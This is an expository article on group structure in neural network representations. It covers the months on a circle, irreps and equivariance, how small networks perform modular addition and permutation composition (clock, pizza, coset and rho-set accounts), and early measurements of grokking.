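# Group structure and geometry in neural network representations, and what they say about generalisation

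## What it means for a representation to be a manifold with group structure

Each layer of a neural network turns an input into a list of numbers, called activations. This list is the network's representation of the input at that layer. The representations of related inputs often form regular shapes. Language models place the names of the twelve months on a rough circle, in calendar order, and the names of stars on something like a sphere. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) traces both shapes to the statistics of text. Circles and spheres are highly symmetric, and mathematicians describe symmetry using groups. Researchers who study the geometry of representations ask whether such shapes have the structure of a group, where that structure comes from and whether the network uses it. They also ask whether they can predict from the geometry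 how well a network will do on inputs it has not seen.

### Activations as points on a manifold

A layer with 4,096 neurons gives each input 4,096 coordinates, so each input is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Most of that space is empty. For example, when a cup is photographed as it rotates on a turntable, thousands of pixel values and activations change, but they all depend on one number, the angle. Over a full turn, the activations trace a closed curve. This curve is a simple manifold, which is a smooth shape that looks flat from close up, as the Earth's surface does to someone standing on it. The intrinsic dimension of a manifold is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. A curve has intrinsic dimension one and a surface has two, however many neurons the layer has.

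The idea that real data have this form predates the current interest in language models. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013) describes the hypothesis that high-dimensional data tend to lie near a low-dimensional manifold. It gives the example of images of a solid object under changing light and camera position, and attributes the low dimension mostly to the constraints of physical law.

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) starts from the values that a concept can take. These might form an interval (the year a song came out), a circle (anything that repeats) or a rectangle (places on a map). If a network's activations vary continuously with the value, and no two values share the same activations, then the interval becomes a curve, the circle a loop and the rectangle a sheet. These conditions fix little beyond the topology, so a loop stays closed but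 may stretch, dent and twist through many dimensions. Early plots of month activations showed a neat ring in the first two principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most). *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) added the third component and found that the ring bends in that direction too.

Estimates of intrinsic dimension are usually far below the number of neurons. Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018), in *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, put it at 16 for a face-recognition network and 19 for an image classifier, both with 512 coordinates. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peaks of about 19 to 22 in six language models with between 768 and 2,048 coordinates, or 1 to 3 per cent of the number of coordinates. These figures deserve some caution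 because an estimator works from finitely many points and assumes a smooth shape between them. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) points out that stretching a manifold by a large factor along one coordinate makes its measured dimension one, whatever its true dimension. The estimates also change from layer to layer in every earlier study that *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reviews.

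### The months as a group

A group is a set of transformations that one can compose and undo. Composing any two members must give another member, and the way one brackets a longer sequence must not change the result. One member leaves everything unchanged, and every member has an inverse that reverses it. The twelve shifts between months, from "no months later" to "eleven months later", meet these conditions. Moving forward nine months and then five more lands on the same month as moving forward two, because fourteen months is a full year plus two months. This is addition modulo 12, and mathematicians write the group as $\mathbb{Z}_{12}$.

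The group here is the set of shifts, and the shifts move the months. A group action is a rule for how each element of a group moves the points of a set, where composing two elements composes their moves. The orbit of a point is the set of all positions the group can move it to. The shifts can move January to any month, so the twelve months form a single orbit. Under the group of all rotations in three dimensions, the orbit of a point on a sphere is the whole sphere.

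To put the months on a circle, number them from 0 for January to 11 for December and place month $m$ at an angle of $30m$ degrees:

$$p(m) = (\cos 30m^\circ,\ \sin 30m^\circ).$$

"One month later" is then a rotation by 30 degrees, which is multiplication by the matrix

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} \cos 30^\circ & -\sin 30^\circ \\ \sin 30^\circ & \cos 30^\circ \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.866 & -0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.866 \end{pmatrix}.$$

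Multiplying $p(m)$ by $R$ gives the next month, and this works for December too, because twelve steps of 30 degrees make a full turn. Moving $a$ months on means applying $R$ a total of $a$ times. Nine months is a turn of 270 degrees and five months a turn of 150, and the product of their matrices is

$$R^9R^5 \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} -0.866 & -0.5 \\ 0.5 & -0.866 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.866 \\ 0.866 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \approx R^2,$$

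a turn of 60 degrees, or two months. Starting from March, nine months on is December, and five more is May. One small matrix does the work of a 12-by-12 table.

Cohen and Welling (2014) argued in *Transformation Properties of Learned Visual Representations* that, in a good visual representation, the product of the matrices for two motions should equal the matrix for the two motions in succession. Otherwise, applying the matrix for a half turn twice might not return an object's representation to its original value.

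Inside a network, the circle will rarely line up with two particular neurons. It may lie in a tilted plane, spread across thousands of neurons. This doesn't change the group structure. If an invertible matrix $F$ changes the coordinates, $R$ becomes $FRF^{-1}$, and each inner $F^{-1}F$ cancels in any product of such matrices. Cohen and Welling call the two versions "equivalent".

### Frequencies and irreps

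The same twelve shifts can also rotate a circle in larger steps. If we place month $m$ at $60m$ degrees instead of $30m$, "one month later" is a rotation by 60 degrees and the calendar runs round the circle twice, so January and July share a point, as do February and August. Moving nine months and then five gives 540 plus 300 degrees, which is 120 degrees beyond two full turns, the same rotation as moving two months. This circle therefore obeys the group law as exactly as the one with 30-degree steps, but it has only six distinct points and doesn't distinguish January from July.

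A sine and cosine pair that completes $k$ cycles over the twelve months is a Fourier mode, and $k$ is its frequency. For this group the Fourier modes are also the irreps. An irrep is a way of writing a group's elements as matrices that no change of coordinates can split into smaller blocks. (The name is short for "irreducible representation", where "representation" does not refer to activations.) A rotation by 30 degrees moves every line through the centre onto a different line, so the 2-by-2 matrix cannot be split into two separate numbers. Frequencies 1 to 5 each give a rotating plane. Frequency 0 leaves everything in place and frequency 6 flips a sign from one month to the next, so each needs only one dimension. Frequencies 7 to 11 are the planes of 5 to 1 turning the other way, so frequencies 0 to 6 give the complete list of irreps.

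With complex numbers, a rotation of the plane is multiplication by a single number, and every irrep of a commutative group is one-dimensional. Rotations in three dimensions do not commute. A book turned 90 degrees about a vertical axis and then 90 degrees about a horizontal one ends up in a different orientation than if the order were reversed. For non-commutative groups like this, some irreps need larger matrices even with complex entries.

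A network can carry several irreps at once. If it represents the months on both the frequency-1 and frequency-2 circles, each month has four coordinates, and the matrix for "one month later" has a 30-degree rotation in one block, a 60-degree rotation in the other and zeros elsewhere. Storan and colleagues measured both circles in word embeddings (vectors that a model derives from how often words occur near each other) and found median steps of 31 and 66 degrees. The combined shape is still a loop of intrinsic dimension one, but it spans four dimensions, so counting principal components gives four. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) warns in general terms that intrinsic dimension and counts based on variance measure different properties and need not agree.

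The extra dimensions may be useful to later layers, which read activations largely through weighted sums. A weighted sum on the frequency-1 circle always gives January and July the same average as April and October, because each pair sits at opposite ends of a diameter, so no weighted sum can pick out January and July together. On the frequency-2 circle, the first coordinate picks them out, since it is +1 for January and July and −1 for April and October. A more winding curve lets a linear readout compute more functions of the concept, and Modell and colleagues suggest that this is why manifolds bend.

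### Equivariance, and where the question came from

These examples specify the matrix by construction, but in a trained network one has to look for it. A representation is equivariant if transforming the input changes the activations by a corresponding fixed transformation, and invariant if the activations do not change.

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, made this definition into a measurement. Write $\phi(x)$ for the activations on an image $x$ and $gx$ for the transformed image. They searched for a map $M_g$ such that

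$$\phi(gx) \approx M_g\,\phi(x),$$

and they required the map to be simple, for example linear, and to be the same for every image. Without those requirements the test is almost empty. If one can recover the image from its activations, some map always exists: recover the image, transform it and run the network again.

They applied the test to AlexNet, an image classifier whose first guess was wrong on 43 per cent of ordinary validation photographs and 75 per cent of the same photographs flipped upside down. A linear map at the first convolutional layer brought the error on flipped photographs back to 43 per cent. A map at the fifth reduced it only to 51 per cent, which fits the view that deeper layers are more specialised to the pictures in the training data. For left-right mirror images, the error was only 44 per cent without any map, and 255 of the fifth layer's 256 channels were approximately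 invariant to the flip. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) later objected that the method handles only affine maps (a linear map plus a shift), needs an optimisation process, and gives results that are not simple to interpret.

A second line of work came from research on disentanglement, which aims for networks that keep different facts about the world in separate parts of their activations. Researchers had used the word for years without an agreed definition when *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) proposed one based on symmetry. Its example is a grid world containing one object, which can move left or right, move up or down, and change colour around a wheel of hues. An object that steps off one edge reappears at the opposite edge. The symmetries of this world form a product of three cyclic groups, one for each kind of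 change. A representation is disentangled with respect to that decomposition if the group acts on the activations, the map from states of the world to activations is equivariant, and the activation space splits into subspaces, each affected by only one factor of the group. If the action is also linear, the paper calls this a linear disentangled representation. For the grid world, it can consist of three circles of the kind used for the months above.

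Counterintuitively, the definition requires rotations about the x, y and z axes to share a subspace, because they do not commute and the group of 3D rotations does not factor along those lines. The definition also depends on which decomposition one chooses. The month group is a product of a cycle of three and a cycle of four, so a network that kept only the frequency-4 circle (a month's place within its quarter) and the frequency-3 circle would have a disentangled representation of the months, though a rather unnatural one. Higgins and colleagues illustrate this dependence with a cycle of four, but that group does not factor, because it has only one subgroup of order two and a product would need at least two. They assume that a natural decomposition is given and leave the search for it to later work.

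They trained an existing model on pictures of the grid world. The model represented each kind of change on its own axis, so moves in the world became shifts along that axis. Because an axis has two ends, the representation lost the wrap-around from one edge of the grid to the other. Learning the full structure proved hard. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) states its main claim in its title, and *Learning Group Structure and Disentangled Representations of Dynamical Environments* (2020) reports no known practical method before its own.

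### Shape, action and use

A plot of a model's activations in which the months form a circle can prompt three different claims. The shape claim is that the points lie on a symmetric figure. The action claim is that changing the input transforms the activations by a map, and that these maps compose as the group's elements do. The use claim is that later layers compute with that map. People often conflate these claims, but evidence for one may not establish the others.

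The shape claim requires activations, a stated way of measuring distance and a comparison that could have contradicted it. Storan and colleagues compared the first four principal components of their month embeddings with the circles that their theory predicts, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.96, against 0.35 after shuffling the labels. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows why the way of measuring distance matters: a general change of linear coordinates preserves the dimension of a subspace but not lengths or angles, so it can turn a circle into an ellipse. Inside the attention layers of a transformer, one can apply such a change to the query and key vectors, which the model multiplies together to determine how much each word draws on the others, without altering any output. A statement about angles at those points therefore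 describes one way of writing the model down rather than the function it computes.

The action claim survives such changes, since the extra factors cancel. Testing it requires pairs of inputs that differ by a known change, and the test data must not have been used to fit the map. Suppose one averages the activations for each month over many sentences, which gives twelve vectors in several thousand dimensions. These vectors are almost certainly linearly independent, so some linear map sends each to the next and returns to the start after twelve steps. The same would hold for twelve unrelated nouns in any order. A real test fits "one month later" on some sentences and tries it on others, or confines the map to a plane, fits it on January to August and predicts the remaining months. Only after that does it check whether a shift of nine months followed by a shift of five equals a shift of two.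 Lenc and Vedaldi evaluated their maps on new images, but they fitted a separate map for each transformation, so good error rates do not establish that the maps compose.

A circle might also be a by-product that later computation doesn't use. A network could arrange its months in a circle and still answer every question of the form "what is nine months after March?" from a stored table of 144 entries. A linear probe, which is a linear classifier or regression that researchers fit to activations, can show only that the activations contain the information. To show that the network uses it, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output. Modell did this for release dates in Llama 2-7b, an open-weights language model. He found a curve of years in the model's activations, added vectors that trace the curve, and moved the model's completions about songs, films and books towards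 a year of his choice. This is good evidence that the model uses position along the curve, but it isn't evidence of a group, because the dates run from 1950 to 2020 and a shift of thirty years from 2010 falls outside that range. The matching experiment for months would rotate the activations by 60 degrees in the plane of the circle and test whether the model answers as if the month were two later, whichever month it started from. AlexNet is an intermediate case. Its later layers could classify from the corrected activations, but Lenc and Vedaldi inserted the correcting map, and the network had never computed with it.

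### Three senses of generalisation

"Generalisation" is used just as loosely. Most often it means in-distribution generalisation, which is performance on new samples of the same kind as the training data. AlexNet's 43 per cent is an example. A network with plenty of data can generalise well in this sense without any group structure, since most test inputs have near neighbours in the training set.

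Generalisation can also mean performance on held-out combinations of known parts. There are 144 ways to pair a month with a shift. If a network is trained on 100 of them and tested on the other 44, every month and every shift will have appeared in training, but not in those pairings. Group structure can help most here, because a network that has learned the rotation $R$ can compute all 144 answers, including the 44 missing from a memorised table. Small networks trained on such sums sometimes begin to get the held-out pairs right long after they have fitted the training pairs, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Higgins and colleagues expected something similar, writing that later tasks could use "novel recombinations of values within the subspaces for improved generalisation", but they did not test it.

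Out-of-distribution generalisation is performance on inputs that differ systematically from the training data, such as the upside-down photographs that raised AlexNet's error from 43 to 75 per cent. With the months, one could train a network on shifts of up to eleven months and then test it on a shift of forty. Forty months is three full years and four months, so in the group it equals a shift of four. The network may still get it wrong, because it must also map the number 40 to the right rotation, and a perfect circle of months does not guarantee that. The circle would also not help with a change outside the group, such as month names in a script that was absent from the training data.

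## What networks trained on group operations compute

To find out whether a network can build group structure and use it, researchers train small networks on part of a group's multiplication table and test them on the rest. The network receives two elements of the group and has to output their product. Researchers have a complete mathematical description of this task, which they lack for photographs or English sentences, so they can compare it with the trained network's weights.

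### Addition modulo 113

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. Each number is a separate token, and nothing in the input indicates that 5 is closer to 6 than to 80. Four attention heads carry information from the two numbers to the position where the network gives its answer, and a hidden layer of 512 neurons follows. The training set was 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network fitted these early, and after about 10,000 passes through them it also got nearly all the others right.

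By their account, the trained network adds in three steps. Write $w_k = 2\pi k/p$, where $p$ is the modulus and $k$ a frequency. The embedding places $a$ on a circle at $(\cos w_k a, \sin w_k a)$, and does the same for $b$. Call the two angles $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$. The attention and hidden layers then compute the coordinates of the summed angle:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$
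$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\sin\beta + \sin\alpha\cos\beta.$$

These are the entries of the product of two rotation matrices, like the product $R^9R^5$ for the months. Finally, the output layer gives each candidate answer $c$ a score (its logit):

$$\cos w_k(a+b-c) = \cos w_k(a+b)\,\cos w_k c + \sin w_k(a+b)\,\sin w_k c.$$

A candidate $c$ scores 1 when it equals $a+b$ modulo $p$ and lower otherwise, and the network outputs the highest-scoring candidate. This last step needs only fixed weights. The middle step is harder because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input.

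To see the steps with smaller numbers, take 9 + 5 modulo 12 at frequency 1. The embedding puts 9 at 270 degrees, which is the point (0, −1), and 5 at 150 degrees, which is (−0.866, 0.5). The formulas give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.866. That is the point at 60 degrees, which belongs to 2. Candidate 2 therefore scores 1, but candidates 1 and 3 are only 30 degrees away and score 0.87, so the right answer wins by just 0.13. Frequency 5 does no better on its own, because its circle puts 7 and 9 next to 2. The two frequencies confuse 2 with different numbers, though, so adding their scores helps:

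| Candidate | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 or 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 or 10 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 7 or 9 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The closest rivals are now 0 and 4, and the margin is 1.

Modulo 113 the problem is much worse, since 113 points lie on each circle and any single frequency leaves a margin of about 0.0015. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Adding the scores from these five frequencies with equal weights gives the right answer 5 and every wrong answer at most 2.6. To reach the same margin with one frequency, the network would have to multiply its scores by about 1,500. That would take larger weights, which their training method penalises.

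Some of the evidence for this account comes from the network's weights. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies appear in the embedding with any strength, and the later layers use five of them. The map from hidden neurons to logits reduces almost entirely to ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along the cosine direction for frequency 14, the neurons' output is mostly 44.6 times the product of the two cosines minus 43.6 times the product of the two sines, which is close to the equal coefficients that the trigonometric identity requires.

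When the researchers removed the ten directions from the hidden activations, the loss (the measure of error that training minimises) rose from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to 5.27, which is worse than guessing. When they kept only those directions, the loss fell to half its original value. So the network depends on the circles, and the rest of the activations are slightly harmful noise. Networks with other primes, more layers and different shares of training data gave broadly similar results.

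### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this procedure the "clock" algorithm and found that changing the architecture can produce a different one. Attention can multiply, because it scales one token's content by an amount that depends on the tokens. The researchers fixed the attention so that it always gave the two numbers equal weight, and trained the network to add modulo 59. The network still learned circular embeddings and reached perfect accuracy, using what they called the "pizza" algorithm.

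This algorithm starts from the midpoint of the two embeddings. On the month circle, the midpoint of 9 and 5 lies at 210 degrees, halfway between the centre and the rim. The midpoint of 1 and 1 is on the rim at 30 degrees. Both pairs sum to 2, and both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. The midpoint of every other pair that sums to 2 is also on that line, and each other sum has its own line. The network therefore only has to identify which line the midpoint is on, or in practice which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in. Doubling the angle does this, since 30 and 210 degrees both double to 60.

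Doubling an angle doesn't require multiplying the inputs. The difference $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and two ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones, can produce an absolute value. The resulting score is

$$|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|\,\cos w_k(a+b-c),$$

which is the clock's score shrunk by a factor that depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are. For 9 and 5 on the month circle the factor is 0.5. For 10 and 4 it is zero, because they sit opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre. So is the midpoint of 9 and 3, which have a different sum. A pizza network thus has a second reason to use several circles, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

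Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the algorithms apart. When they kept only one circle in the embedding of the fixed-attention network, its accuracy dropped to 33 per cent, and it failed completely at certain distances between $a$ and $b$. With three circles, its accuracy was 91 per cent. The ordinary transformer's accuracy did not depend on distance in this way, and three circles gave it perfect accuracy. With one circle, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the fixed-attention network's logits, and the clock formula explained 75 per cent. The researchers also trained transformers with mixtures of the two kinds of attention and found a fairly sharp boundary between pizza and clock, which moved as the networks got wider.

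Many of their networks did neither. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers passed their strict test for circular embeddings. The others had embeddings shaped like lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study. A network can therefore reach perfect accuracy on a cyclic group without having a circular embedding.

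The explanation of how the hidden layer doubles the angle also came later. Zhong and colleagues had checked the doubling by listing the layer's outputs for every possible input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) describes the layer as a numerical integral, where each neuron supplies one sample and the output weights add up the samples.

Later work has questioned whether clock and pizza are separate algorithms at all. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes, as its title suggests, one algorithm for both. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, looked at the total input to each hidden neuron before the ReLU. They model it as one wave in $a$ plus one wave in $b$:

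$$\cos(w_k a + \phi) + \cos(w_k b + \psi).$$

They proved that if $\phi$ and $\psi$ are equal within each neuron, the neurons of one frequency together trace a flat disc, the set of midpoints in the pizza algorithm. If the two phases vary independently, the neurons trace a torus, with one circle for $a$ and another for $b$. Neither case can produce the clock algorithm's single circle.

The proof excludes the clock partly by assumption, because it assumes a sum of two waves, which contains none of the products the clock needs. Stronger evidence comes from the original trained networks of Zhong and colleagues. In the supposed clock network, two principal components explained over 99 per cent of the variance among the neurons of one frequency, and the points filled a disc almost identical to the pizza network's. The supposed clock network's neurons were also most active when $a$ and $b$ were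 close, which was supposed to distinguish a pizza network. A torus appeared only when the two embeddings were fed to the hidden layer side by side instead of being added.

This is convincing about the geometry at that layer. But Zhong and colleagues measured their differences in the logits and in how the logits respond to small changes in each embedding, and a shared disc in the hidden layer does not account for those differences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still follows the older reading and describes the learned algorithm as trigonometric identities.

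### Permutations as matrices

In modular addition, the order of the two numbers makes no difference. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied networks trained on groups where order matters. Their main example is $S_5$, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects. The network has separate embeddings for the left and right elements and one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons, with no attention. They trained it on 40 per cent of the 14,400 products.

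$S_5$ has seven irreps, and two matter most here. The sign irrep maps a permutation to +1 if it takes an even number of swaps and to −1 if it takes an odd number. The standard irrep maps each permutation to a 4-by-4 matrix. Shuffling the five coordinates of a vector doesn't change their sum, so a vector whose coordinates sum to zero keeps that property. These vectors form a four-dimensional space, and the matrix describes how the permutation moves them.

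Write $\rho(a)$ for the matrix of $a$ in some irrep. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ in its embeddings, multiplies them in the hidden layer to get $\rho(ab)$, and scores each candidate $c$ by

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big),$$

where the trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is largest for the identity matrix, which appears when $c = ab$. For a rotation by an angle $\theta$ the trace is $2\cos\theta$, so the algorithm for modular addition is a special case.

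The network showed strong signs of irreps throughout. Traces from the sign and standard irreps together explained 85 per cent of the variance in the logits, and the other irreps contributed nothing. The embedding matrices could have had rank 120 but had rank 17, with one dimension for the sign irrep and sixteen for the entries of the standard irrep's 4-by-4 matrices. Seven neurons handled the sign irrep, 119 handled the standard one and two were always off. The matrices $\rho(ab)$ could be recovered almost exactly from the hidden activations. They accounted for only 11 per cent of the variance of the standard irrep's neurons, but removing them raised the loss from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to 7.55. Removing the much larger parts that depend on $a$ or $b$ alone did not change the loss.

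The same pattern appeared for seven groups and in both transformers and networks without attention. Which irreps a network learned varied from run to run, even with the same data and architecture. In 50 runs on $S_5$, most networks learned the sign and standard irreps, some learned others as well, and none learned the six-dimensional one.

### Permutations as cosets

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) recreated this setup for $S_5$ and for $S_6$, the 720 permutations of six objects, and reached a different conclusion. Its account depends on subgroups and cosets. A subgroup is a subset of a group that is itself a group, such as the shifts of 0, 3, 6 and 9 months. A coset is the set formed by composing every member of a subgroup with one fixed element. Adding one month to each of those shifts gives the coset {1, 4, 7, 10}, and adding two gives {2,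 5, 8, 11}. The cosets of a subgroup divide the group into parts of equal size. In a group where order matters, composing on the left and on the right can give different cosets.

In $S_5$, the 24 permutations that leave 5 where it is form a subgroup. The permutations that send 5 to 1 form one of its cosets, and those that send 5 to 2 form another. If $ab$ means "first $b$, then $a$", the product sends 5 to 1 exactly when $b$ sends 5 to some number $j$ and $a$ sends $j$ to 1. One neuron can test for this. Its input from $a$ is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on which number $a$ sends to 1. Its input from $b$ is the negative of the value on the same scale for the number that $b$ sends 5 to. If $a$ sends that same number to 1, the two inputs sum to zero.

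The ReLU also turns negative totals into zero, so an output of zero doesn't establish that the product sends 5 to 1. A positive output shows that it does not, and a second neuron with the signs reversed detects the mismatches that the first one misses. A network with a test like this for each of the 25 combinations of starting number and destination can identify the product by elimination.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on $S_5$ and 100 on $S_6$. For each neuron, they searched all the subgroups for one whose cosets best explained the neuron's values. For the vast majority of neurons, the variation within cosets was less than a millionth of the neuron's total variation. The typical $S_5$ network had 24 neurons for which it was more than a hundred-thousandth of the total, and removing them left the network's accuracy at 100 per cent.

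They then tested predictions of the coset account by altering the networks. Reversing the sign of both contributions to every neuron should be harmless, because values that cancelled will still cancel, and accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. Reversing only one of them should severely reduce accuracy, and it fell to zero. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value should help, since one neuron could then detect mismatches in both directions. The loss fell from $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to below $10^{-12}$, even though the networks had not been trained with absolute values.

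### Why the same weights allowed two readings

Both teams agreed that the weights concentrate on particular irreps. Stander and colleagues considered this a side effect of the cosets. Apart from the sign irrep, they found no evidence that the network stores or multiplies the irreps' matrices.

Much of the original evidence could not have distinguished between the two accounts. In the standard irrep, the trace of a permutation's matrix is the number of objects the permutation leaves in place, minus one. The permutation $abc^{-1}$ leaves one object in place for each object that $ab$ and $c$ send to the same destination, so its trace is the number of these agreements minus one. In the coset account, the network counts the sets of the form "all permutations that send $i$ to $j$" that contain both $ab$ and $c$. This count is also the number of agreements. The two scores differ by a constant, so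 logits that fit one fit the other equally well.

Recovering $\rho(ab)$ from the hidden layer does not show which algorithm the network uses either. The logits are weighted sums of the hidden activations. If the logits follow the traces for every candidate $c$, one can solve for the entries of $\rho(ab)$ from the logits, and therefore from the hidden activations, whichever algorithm the network uses. Removing the hidden-layer directions that encode $\rho(ab)$ would damage a coset network too.

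Stander and colleagues argued, with some evidence, that the network computes with cosets and that irreps are only incidental. The output weights of neurons that responded to the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81. The average was about zero for neurons that shared only a family of related subgroups, and therefore often an irrep.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tried to settle the dispute and found a structure that both teams had missed. In the standard irrep of $S_5$, there are five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space that the matrices only ever exchange with one another. For $S_4$, the corresponding vectors point to the four corners of a tetrahedron. Wu and colleagues call such a collection a $\rho$-set. A neuron's weight for an input $x$ has the form

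$$\mathbf{b}^{\top}\rho(x)\,\mathbf{a},$$

where $\mathbf{b}$ is a vector from the $\rho$-set and $\mathbf{a}$ is a fixed direction. This is a combination of the entries of $\rho(x)$, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. It also takes only a few distinct values, because $\rho(x)$ can carry $\mathbf{b}$ to only five positions, and so it is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had observed. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's weights have both properties exactly when they have this form.

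Both teams had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. The irrep account did not explain how ReLU neurons multiply matrices. The coset account required cancellation in the right cases but did not specify how large the total should be in the others, and a network with poorly chosen values would fail. In the new account, a circuit has a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors in the $\rho$-set, and these neurons all share the same direction $\mathbf{a}$. The total score for a candidate $z$ and inputs $x$ and $y$ then depends only on $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, which is the identity when $z = xy$. This makes the network equivariant in each input separately, although the architecture does not require it.

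The account also explains why, in the earlier results, networks learned the standard irrep of $S_5$ far more often than the other four-dimensional irrep. The smallest $\rho$-set for the standard irrep has five vectors, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons. The smallest for the other irrep has ten vectors, so a complete circuit needs 100 neurons.

To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned each one into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. A correct explanation should let the program do this faster than checking every input. They trained 100 networks on $S_5$. Checking every input took an average of 2.2 seconds per network, while the program based on $\rho$-sets took 0.75 seconds. This program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks, but gave no guarantee for about half. Many of those networks did not fit the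 explanation, for example because $\mathbf{a}$ varied between neurons or some pairs of vectors were missing. The program based on cosets gave no guarantee for any network.

That failure is only weak evidence against the coset account, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, because the program had to assume the worst case wherever that account was incomplete. They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network for which the coset account could not hold, and the results went in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but the original results support it less than they seemed to. The dispute is settled for individual neurons and for roughly half of the networks. In the rest, each neuron fits an irrep and a set of cosets, but no single account yet explains how the neurons combine.

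### What carries over to other networks

For the modular addition network of Nanda and colleagues, there is good evidence for all three claims from the previous section: shape, action and use. The embedding consists of circles. Sums of $\cos w_k(a+b-c)$ over five frequencies explain 95 per cent of the variance in the logits for all 12,769 pairs, most of them absent from training, so the rotations compose as the group requires. Removing the circles destroys the network's performance. For permutations, the evidence that networks use irreps is just as strong, but the full action is established only for the networks that the $\rho$-set account covers. Both disputes show that it is much easier to establish that a network uses a structure than to identify the algorithm it runs.

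The networks in these experiments generalise to held-out combinations of familiar elements. The addition network's entire vocabulary is 113 numbers, so it cannot be tested on a new number, and the experiments provide no evidence about how networks handle new kinds of input.

These experiments also provide little evidence about networks trained on natural data. Here the group is the whole task, every label is exact, and training continues for tens or hundreds of thousands of passes under a penalty on large weights. A language model encounters months while learning many other things, and it could easily memorise the few sums it needs. Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis took a lot of manual work on a task that a single circuit solves, and Chughtai and colleagues did not test larger models or practical tasks. The experiments show that ordinary training can produce group structure that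 a network then uses, but not how often this happens. They also suggest what to look for elsewhere, such as several frequencies at once. Stander and colleagues point out that they had every possible input, a small network and a mathematical basis for every function it could compute, and two teams still interpreted the same weights differently.

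## Whether group structure appears when such networks start to generalise

The networks in the previous section had finished training. If such a network gets held-out pairs right because it has learned circles or irrep matrices, these structures should be present by the time its held-out accuracy rises. Researchers can check this by saving copies of the network during training and measuring each one.

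### One training run

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on a random half of the 9,312 possible divisions modulo 97. It got nearly all of that half right in under 1,000 steps. On the held-out half, it did little better than chance until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. Its loss on the held-out half rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall again, so anyone monitoring that loss would probably have stopped the run before the network generalised.

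The delay depends on how much of the table is in the training set. On $S_5$, when the training set held 25 to 30 per cent of the products, each percentage point removed lengthened the median delay by 40 to 50 per cent. At that rate, going from 30 to 25 per cent makes the delay five to eight times as long. Grokking is typical of training sets that are only just large enough. With plenty of data, the training and held-out curves rise almost together.

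Power and colleagues also tried several changes to the training method. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, was the most effective. It more than halved the data the networks needed to generalise, compared with most of the alternatives. They left it out of the division run to show how late generalisation can begin.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies their finished addition network used, so they measured in two ways how much copies saved earlier in training relied on those frequencies.

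The restricted loss is computed from only the parts of the logits that vary as $\cos w_k(a+b)$ and $\sin w_k(a+b)$ at the five frequencies, plus a constant. A low value means the circles alone are enough to give the right answers.

The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing the five frequencies and keeping everything else. Memorised answers should be spread over all the frequencies, so removing five should barely raise the loss of a network that has only memorised. A high excluded loss means that the network depends on the circles even for the training pairs.

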